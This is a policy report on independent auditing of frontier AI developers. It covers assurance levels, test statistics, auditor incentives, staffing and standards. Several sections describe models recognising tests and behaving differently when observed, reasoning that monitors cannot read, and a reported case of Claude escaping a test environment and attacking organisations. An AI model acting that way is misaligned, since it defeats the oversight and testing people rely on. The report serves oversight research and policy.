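Suppose a developer secretly trains a model without safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor would accept a written statement that no such model exists. An AAL-2 auditor might notice a gap in the records of computing power, but only if it fell within the sample of records they checked. An AAL-3 auditor should discover any large secret run by accounting for all the company's computing power, and AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small ones.

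The levels measure confidence in a finding, not how safe a company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, a goal they thought feasible by mid-2026. METR's later work at Anthropic lasted months and included interviews and internal data, as AAL-2 requires, but it covered one subject rather than the company's practices as a whole.

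AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that are not ready. Auditors would need a reliable way to prove what a company's chips have computed, and AAL-4 would also require hardware that reveals tampering. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Very uncertain estimates put the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Enron paid $25 million for its financial audit in 2000, so price alone is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from buying a thorough AI audit.

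### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor asks a model for help with a weapon 300 times, and it refuses every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been lucky. Call the chance of failure on each attempt *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians often look for the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

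(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. If the true rate were higher than 1%, an auditor would see 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million attempts |
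|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

For a service with many millions of users, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high if each failure could help someone build a weapon. Testing for a rate that low takes about 300,000 trials, which is practical only when each trial is short and a computer can grade the answers. Tests of agents take much longer. AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 had 122 runs across seven models, an average of about 17 each. Seventeen clean runs would support only the claim that a model misbehaves less than about 16% of the time.

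Even these bounds depend on assumptions that an auditor often cannot justify. The trials have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of the same question are not, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. The trials also have to resemble real use, which changes as people connect the model to new tools or think of new things to ask it.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose their questions at random. Someone who finds the one phrasing in 100,000 that works can reuse it and share it. Red-teamers don't search at random either, so when they find no weakness, an auditor can't use that result to estimate how often the system fails.

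### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other 30 trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor learns almost nothing about its behaviour in real use.

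Models' ability to recognise tests was already a practical concern in 2025. Researchers at Apollo and the MATS training programme used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were good at telling tests from real conversations, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. That autumn, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when it was being tested.

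AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews and a review of research, found that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behavior. The experts disagreed about whether a scenario designed to tempt a model into misbehaving still provides meaningful evidence. AISI thought that existing oversight methods largely worked for the models of the time but would probably become less effective.

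A model's behaviour may also depend on who is testing it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that some frontier models behaved differently when they inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher or worked at certain AI organisations. For example, they could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects were small on average and varied between models, but an auditor who logs in with a work email address could unknowingly change the result.

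#### Reasoning that an auditor cannot read

Auditors used to have a partial remedy, because a model that recognised a test sometimes wrote this in its chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this evidence was useful but might be fragile. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the August study, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones.

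Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's tests, reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model AISI had tested, the figure was about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra could therefore do much more thinking where an auditor cannot read it, though this doesn't prove that it hides its reasoning in normal use.

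*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An audit that relies on queries and the chain of thought, as AAL-1 does, is therefore likely to become less informative unless developers change how they build models.

Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Records of real use are well suited to this, particularly those from internal deployment, where developers often give models wide permissions. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an auditor needs tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared in the records, and records of real use to check whether those tests were realistic. Model internals may help to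 show whether a model recognised a test, but auditors should be cautious about this evidence because the lie detectors performed poorly on new kinds of lie.

### How long does a finding stay valid?

A finding about a model applies to the version and safeguards the auditor examined. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a company's monitors can catch an agent that tries to leave its test environment. In April the company gives the agent a new tool that the monitors don't cover. The March finding was correct, but nobody should rely on it any more. If the auditor also found that the head of safety can stop a release, that finding may still hold, because the company has not changed that rule.

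Auditors should check different things at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as training runs and releases when they happen, and using software to continuously monitor changes in filters, settings and model behavior. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse when one of them changed.

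Several kinds of change could trigger a new check:

- a new model, or further training of an existing one
- a new tool, wider permissions or a looser filter
- a serious incident, or a newly discovered way around a safeguard
- a change in who can approve or stop a release

If every update required a full audit, the auditor of a company that updates its models every few weeks would never finish. After a small change, the auditor should usually repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect. But there is no agreement on how large a change has to be before it matters. In accounting, an error matters if it is large enough to mislead investors, and auditors have long experience of judging this. AI auditors have no comparable measure for a gain in a model's abilities.

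The auditor also has to know when the model has changed. A developer could promise to announce its updates, but an AAL-2 auditor would also check that the audited and released models are the same by comparing statistical patterns in their answers. Even simple checks may be hard to sustain. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and soaring computing costs were already squeezing the researchers who test frontier models.

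### Can auditors see secrets safely?

Developers have good reasons to worry about wide access. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that white-box access might let them reconstruct some of its weights. A tester could also misuse a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them.

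The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry group, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" if they are rigorous, secure and fit for purpose. The "where appropriate" condition is reasonable, but a company could use it to refuse almost any assessment if the company alone decides what is appropriate.

Other industries already let outsiders examine valuable secrets. In a merger, a small "clean team" may read the other company's confidential files in a closed room and pass on only its conclusions. An AI developer could give auditors company laptops, keep the weights on its own servers and log every file the auditors open. It could also let different auditors see different parts of the system, so no single leak would expose everything. In the lie-detection experiment, an interface that returned only one internal layer would have provided most of the benefit for most of the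 models, and it would reveal less than a copy of the weights.

Secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer, might eventually reduce the need for auditors and developers to trust each other. An auditor's test and a company's model can run together in an enclave without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in public use. Until such tools work with frontier models, on-site access is more practical. Auditors would still remember what they saw on site, so developers would need confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks.

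Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that can watch the tests or keep the questions can train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe, and a promise from the company not to train on the questions or answers. This is harder to arrange in the company's building and on its computers, which is a drawback of on-site access.

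Precautions against harm to outsiders also take time. After the incident in July 2026, AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

If a company still refuses to share necessary evidence, the auditor should not leave the subject out of the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when the company has no adequate reason for refusing, as accounting standards already allow. Such a rule would give a developer with a good record a reason to show it to the auditor.

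## Who should choose, pay and oversee the auditor?

Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, each developer picks its own auditor, so a developer that dislikes one report can hire someone else to write the next. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors report unfavourably whenever a company withholds evidence, but an auditor who does this may soon lose the company as a client.

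### What does an honest report cost the auditor?

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one AI developer and could expect to keep the contract for another five years. It then finds a serious fault. Reporting the fault would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million. If the auditor passes the developer anyway, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out, which would cost the auditor $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business from other clients. The expected penalty is therefore 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million. Because this is less than the $2 million it would expect to lose by reporting the fault, an auditor that cared only about money would pass the developer.

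These numbers are invented, but the comparison applies generally. A false pass is profitable if q × V is greater than p × L, where q is how much being honest raises the chance of losing the client, V is the future profit from that client, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is the loss if caught. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected penalty for a false pass |
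|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| The auditor also makes $2 million a year from consulting for the developer | $6 million | $0.5 million |
| Someone rechecks enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 25% | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| An outside body chooses the auditor and ignores whether past reports were favourable | $0 | $0.5 million |

Honesty is the cheaper choice only in the last two rows.

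Many auditors would report the fault anyway, out of professional pride or because they worry about the danger. But the temptation to keep quiet is stronger in frontier AI audits than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, while an AI auditor known for strictness could lose most of its market by upsetting three or four companies. The penalty for missing a fault may also be small, since Illinois sets none for a careless auditor and a small firm cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm the fault causes.

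### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, many of its most polluting plants needed a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollution in its air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

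But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800. Many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. It had four parts:

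1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

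The researchers also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of readings as above the limit, while the repeat measurements found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low readings.

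The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better firms joining the experiment.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense, because a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases when it was under one and a half times the limit.

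The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 0.5% of readings reduced the fall to 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive".

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they cannot tell how much each one mattered. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but the timing of this change was not randomised. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

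Gujarat's old system already required rotation and technical qualifications and let officials revoke certificates, but auditors still gave false readings. Those safeguards did little while plants could choose a lenient auditor and nobody rechecked the work.

### Would the same reforms work for frontier AI?

Random assignment is harder when there are very few clients and the auditors are specialised. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all trained to make the same measurements. A lottery among AI assessors might send experts on biological weapons to examine a company's computer security. An official could instead draw from a shortlist for each subject, but would have no choice if only one group qualified.

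A new auditor also needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in industries where they first have to learn a client's books. A three-year assignment that the developer could not end would let an AI auditor report problems in the first year without worrying about losing the work.

Repeat checks could work well for questions of fact. A second team could confirm that the company tested the model it released, or rerun a sample of the auditor's tests. Rechecking a model is in one respect easier than rechecking a pollution measurement, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

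No instrument can measure whether a safety framework is adequate. Two honest teams could examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they reduce the risk enough. In such cases, paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would reward them for agreeing with whoever checks their work, so a regulator should probably limit these bonuses to questions with a clear answer.

Honest emissions reports changed what plants did mainly where severe penalties were likely. Illinois's penalties are trivial for the largest AI developers, so even a perfectly independent auditor might not change their behavior there unless its findings brought bad publicity.

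### Other ways to choose and pay

Companies could also fund auditors jointly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each would contribute $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

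The fund would probably have enough money, since even the most thorough grades of AI audit might cost only several million dollars a year. Deciding who controls it is harder. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If membership were voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report, putting the fund under the same pressure auditors face now. A compulsory levy, like the fees that pay for the PCAOB, would avoid this but would require a law.

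| Design | Where it exists or who proposes it | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses, and the report discloses conflicts | Illinois law | Companies can find auditors who know their technology | They can still drop a strict one |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The Gujarat experiment | Bad news does not cost the auditor its client | Officials may choose badly |
| A pooled levy pays for audits | Koivula and Tlaie | No company pays its own auditor | Companies may control the pool or leave it |
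| Government staff do the audit | The European Commission's powers over AI developers | They have no client to lose | Staff shortages and political pressure |
| Auditors rotate | Listed companies in the UK | One contract is worth less to the auditor | Each new auditor starts with less knowledge |
| Auditors may not sell certain other services to the client | US company accounts | Removes a large source of income at risk | The audit fee is still at risk |
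| Officials can revoke an auditor's licence | The FRONTIER Act | The auditor has more to lose | Someone has to discover the bad audits |

Several of these designs would work better together. Rotation, for example, shortens each contract, but an auditor still wants to please its next client unless someone other than the client appoints it. Compulsory rotation is also politically difficult. Congress left it out of its 2002 reform of company audits, although three former SEC chairmen supported it.

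The most promising arrangement for severe risks is probably one in which a regulator appoints a licensed auditor for several years, a compulsory levy funds the audits, and a separate team rechecks some of the work. Under a voluntary accord, companies could at least agree not to dismiss an auditor before a fixed term ends.

The think tank interface makes a less drastic proposal for Europe, in which the EU's AI Office would accredit assessors, and the EU and its member states would support new ones with grants and competitions. Developers might then have more assessors to choose from, but they would presumably still choose their own.

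### Would competition make auditors better or more lenient?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect competition among licensed verifiers to attract talented people and improve methods. King argues that no AI developer would want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more than its rivals.

A developer can want a fast, cheap audit without wanting a thorough one. Industrial plants in Gujarat could choose among many pollution auditors, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Careful audits mostly benefit members of the public, who don't choose the auditor.

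Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verification organizations, expects revocable licences to solve this problem. In its view, verifiers should compete on methods while working to one public standard, and the government should withdraw a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". If bad work came to light quickly, the risk of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason to be careful.

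A verifier's track record may not reveal whether it is too lenient about catastrophic risks. Suppose a lenient verifier approves a model that has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is (499/500)^10, or about 98%, so the verifier would very likely keep a clean record while a stricter rival lost clients. Smaller incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, would give officials more evidence, but officials would still need to recheck audits before anything went wrong.

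A regulator could also test the verifiers. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman, who in 2012 proposed secretly changing what an inspector is supposed to monitor and seeing whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, officials could give verifiers a model with a planted fault, or records with a missing test, and publish which verifiers noticed. Developers would then find it harder to defend choosing a verifier that had missed obvious problems.

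#### When is a weak audit worse than none?

A lenient auditor's approval is very weak evidence that a developer has no serious fault. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious hidden fault, and auditors never fail a developer without one. An auditor that catches 80% of the faults passes 84 developers, of which 4, or about 5%, are faulty. An auditor that catches only 10% passes 98 developers, of which 18, or about 18%, are faulty, which is barely lower than the 20% before the audit.

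The harm comes when people treat the two passes alike. A hospital that would have run its own tests might skip them, or legislators might decide the problem no longer needs a law. In Gujarat, the regulator knew the audits were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so the audits probably misled few officials. But the plants still had to pay for them, and the regulator lacked the information it needed to act.

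Even an independent auditor can give false reassurance if it is assigned to examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed auditing system could overlook the most important ways in which AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that assessments may achieve little if their findings do not influence a developer's decisions.

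### What would count as independent?

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions for assessors who work inside AI companies. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for at least the following:

- **Independence.** A developer should not own or govern its assessor, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
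- **Variety.** Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Assessors should be able to publish their findings and speak freely to the board. Redactions should be narrow and subject to a time limit.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Assessors need secure funding and some protection from lawsuits if their findings embarrass the company.
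- **Access.** Assessors should see what the company's own senior risk staff can see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The signers included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, Miranda Bogen, the Center for Democracy and Technology's chief technologist. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would seem to fail the independence condition, since Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI would fail the access and transparency conditions, because OpenAI limits what Transluce sees and bars it from publishing results on internal models.

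Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, draws on the accounting and security professions. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the auditor's quality. She also wants every report to state what the auditor left out, since customers could mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. In her example, an assessor finds a serious security flaw, and the developer then disputes it or tries to narrow the audit's scope.

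Her proposals are sensible, but they would do less than the forum's letter to protect an assessor who refuses to back down, because disclosure and quality review do not secure the assessor's income. The funding requested in the letter would continue after an unflattering report, which directly reduces the financial cost of honesty in the calculation above.

### Do nonprofits avoid the conflict?

Even assessors that take no fees from the companies, such as METR and Transluce, have reason to stay on good terms with them. An assessor that fell out with a developer would have to pay for its own computing and would lose access to unreleased models, which no donor can provide.

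Some groups depend less on their relationships with developers. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". That independence is valuable, but a group without such a relationship usually can't check what happens inside a company.

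Donors can also have conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support AI assessors. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil industry watchdog with similar backers. He also dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", though many people in the field disagree with him.

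The links should be disclosed, but they don't show which way a donor would push. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring findings, while one who fears a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. A good test, which Bak-Coleman quotes from METR's policy on conflicts of interest, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

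#### Staff who change sides

Few people know how frontier models work from the inside, and many of them have worked for a developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that these former employees may still own shares in the developer and be unable to sell them yet. Assessors may also hope to work for the company they are assessing.

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that addresses conflicts of interest, in December 2025. It covers staff who "simultaneously" work for the company under assessment or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who left such a company last month or have a job offer from one. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

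He cites METR's own disclosures to show that the gap matters. One evaluator on its assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the standard's question about simultaneous employment. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, and its report contradicted Anthropic on an important point. Even so, an evaluator negotiating for a job with the company being assessed should normally step away from the assessment until the talks end.

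Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling its assessor but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. Nothing in the companies' announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, and readers would need that information whatever Goodfire found about OpenAI.

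The forum is in a similar position to the accountants who once wrote their own rules. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and now chairs it, so an assessor leads the body that defines independence for assessors. The forum's members know the practical problems better than almost anyone, and they accept in their letter that others will have to codify and enforce such conditions. A regulator could borrow most of the text, bar former employees from assessing their old company for a set period, and let specialists with milder conflicts give advice without writing the conclusions. Heart specialists in the US already follow a rule like this last one when they write treatment guidelines. Experts with ties to a drug's maker or its competitors can discuss a guideline but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

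## Are there enough auditors and agreed standards?

There are probably enough qualified people to give each of the largest AI developers a basic compliance audit every year, but not to examine all of them in depth. Standards are less developed. Auditors can already choose from several, but none sets a minimum level of safety for frontier models.

### Who could do the work?

Specialist evaluators know frontier models best, but Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. AISI was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body and doesn't sell audits. If Apollo has not grown much since January, the six people it assigned to OpenAI are about a third of its staff.

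| Group | Examples | Strengths | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Testing models for dangerous abilities and deception | Staff, and experience of auditing whole companies |
| Accounting firms | KPMG, PwC, Schellman | Many trained auditors, long practice in checking controls and evidence | Knowledge of how frontier models behave |
| Cybersecurity assessors | Penetration testers, Booz Allen | Finding ways into computer systems | Experience of attacks that are specific to AI |
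| New specialist firms | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Testing the AI agents that businesses use | A record of auditing frontier developers |

Accountants are keen to do this work. PwC sells assurance over AI systems, and KPMG offers to monitor how clients' AI agents behave (Bramwell, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report that calls the profession ideally placed to meet demand, though that is partly a sales pitch. *The trust problem with AI*, from British Columbia's accountants' body, CPABC, is more cautious and describes clear criteria for auditing AI as "still emerging".

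Cybersecurity firms have mature methods, and some leading developers already hire them for ordinary security audits. Fewer firms can judge whether a developer protects its model weights well or whether a model resists attacks designed for AI. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore, for example, how often a model writes insecure software.

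No group has all the skills, so most audits will need mixed teams. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the developer's team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, has suggested "dream teams" that combine an audit firm, penetration testers, a safety nonprofit and perhaps an academic. Such teams make better use of specialists, but each still needs some, and AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers (Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

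Political objections may further reduce the number of available auditors. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. If the administration discouraged companies from using METR, for instance, the companies would lose access to one of the few groups that have already worked inside a frontier developer.

Universities are the largest untapped source of potential auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose training graduate students and professors, many of whom have the technical skills but have never conducted an audit. People outside the US and Britain could also help, although they often lack the computing power and access they would need to work alone. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but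 the published record does not show them running any models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined this exercise and twelve African evaluation projects. They found that people who designed tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partly independent.

### How many auditors would the new rules require?

Nobody has published a count, but METR's work at Anthropic allows a rough estimate of the staff time an audit would need. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for about 11 weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, to assess one subject. An Illinois safety framework has to cover ten subjects. If each took as much work and a person worked 46 weeks a year, one audit would need about six person-years.

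The Illinois law does not name the developers it covers, so the table assumes eight.

| Scenario | Developers | Subjects per audit | Person-years needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, narrow audits | 6 | 1 | About 4 |
| White House accord, broad audits | 6 | 10 | About 36 |
| Illinois law | 8 | 10 | About 48 |
| Illinois law, with a second team repeating a fifth of the work | 8 | 10 | About 57 |

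These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Checking whether a company followed a written rule may take much less time than METR's research did, while testing for dangerous biological capabilities may take more. Some of the work needs no knowledge of frontier models. If accountants and security firms handled half the subjects, the specialists would still need to supply about 24 person-years under the Illinois law, more than Apollo's entire January staff could supply in a year.

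The six signatories of the accord can therefore all hire an auditor by 31 December, but they could not all get a broad audit from experienced specialists in 2027 unless those specialists dropped most of their other work. Brundage and colleagues similarly judged that the field could probably provide less demanding audits for every frontier developer, but not the most thorough ones.

Legal risk could reduce the supply of auditors where they are needed most. An auditor usually has much less money than the company it audits, and a developer might sue if its share price fell after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may rationally refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, while ensuring that somebody remains liable if a model causes harm.

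### What standards could an auditor use now?

An auditor can check a frontier developer's compliance with the company's own safety framework. The main published standards cover narrower or different questions.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Whether evaluators had enough access, time and freedom | Which results are acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether its models are safe |
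| ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a certifier is fit to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | Anything about a particular developer |
| EU harmonised standards | How to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Catastrophic risks from frontier models |
| SOC 2 | Controls over an organisation's information systems | How a model behaves |
| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents | The developer's unreleased models |

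The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, whose rules on conflicts of interest have some gaps, also sets conditions for a credible test. Evaluators need at least the ability to send a model open-ended queries, enough computing power to explore what they find, and control over their methods and how they present their results. However, AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, so an evaluator could meet its conditions without asking who approved a release.

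ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. An outside certifier can audit the system and issue a certificate. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm accredited to do this work in May 2025, the first US accreditation was granted in September 2024. More firms have been accredited since, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports.

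The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. Accreditation of certifiers had begun before the standard was ready.

A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the EU's AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and didn't release their first draft, on quality management, for public comment until that October. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

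#### A security report joined to tests of agents

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC launched a joint product that combines two examinations for businesses that sell or use AI (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on the controls over a company's information systems, such as who can read customers' data. For an AIUC-1 certificate, assessors also test how the company's AI agents behave, and they repeat the tests every quarter.

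Desai calls the combination a promising step. Her firm, Schellman, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, so she has a commercial interest in the standard's success. Regular retesting is still an advantage over a yearly certificate, because an agent can change a lot in three months.

AIUC writes a standard for AI agents, accredits the auditors who apply it and sells insurance for agents. The insurance gives it a reason to be strict, since it could lose money on an agent that it wrongly approved. But unlike ISO certifiers, its auditors are not checked by a separate body.

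According to KPMG, which has had one of its own agents certified, the companies with AIUC-1 certificates include Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The certificates mostly cover products that use frontier models. Testing a legal assistant can show whether it leaks a client's documents, but not whether the developer of the underlying model is losing control of a more capable model.

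The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon. The AICPA is revising them and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026)), which is two weeks after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

#### Why a management certificate says little about catastrophe

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not limit what a model may do. Suppose two developers each discover that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and both have a written procedure for such cases, with a named person in charge, a risk assessment and a signed decision. Both could hold a certificate even if one delays the release until its safeguards work and the other records the risk as acceptable and releases the model the next day.

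An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks a sample of records rather than running adversarial tests on the model. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, but Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations during later tests. This doesn't mean the certifier made a mistake, because the certificate covers a management system and doesn't establish that a particular test environment can contain a particular model.

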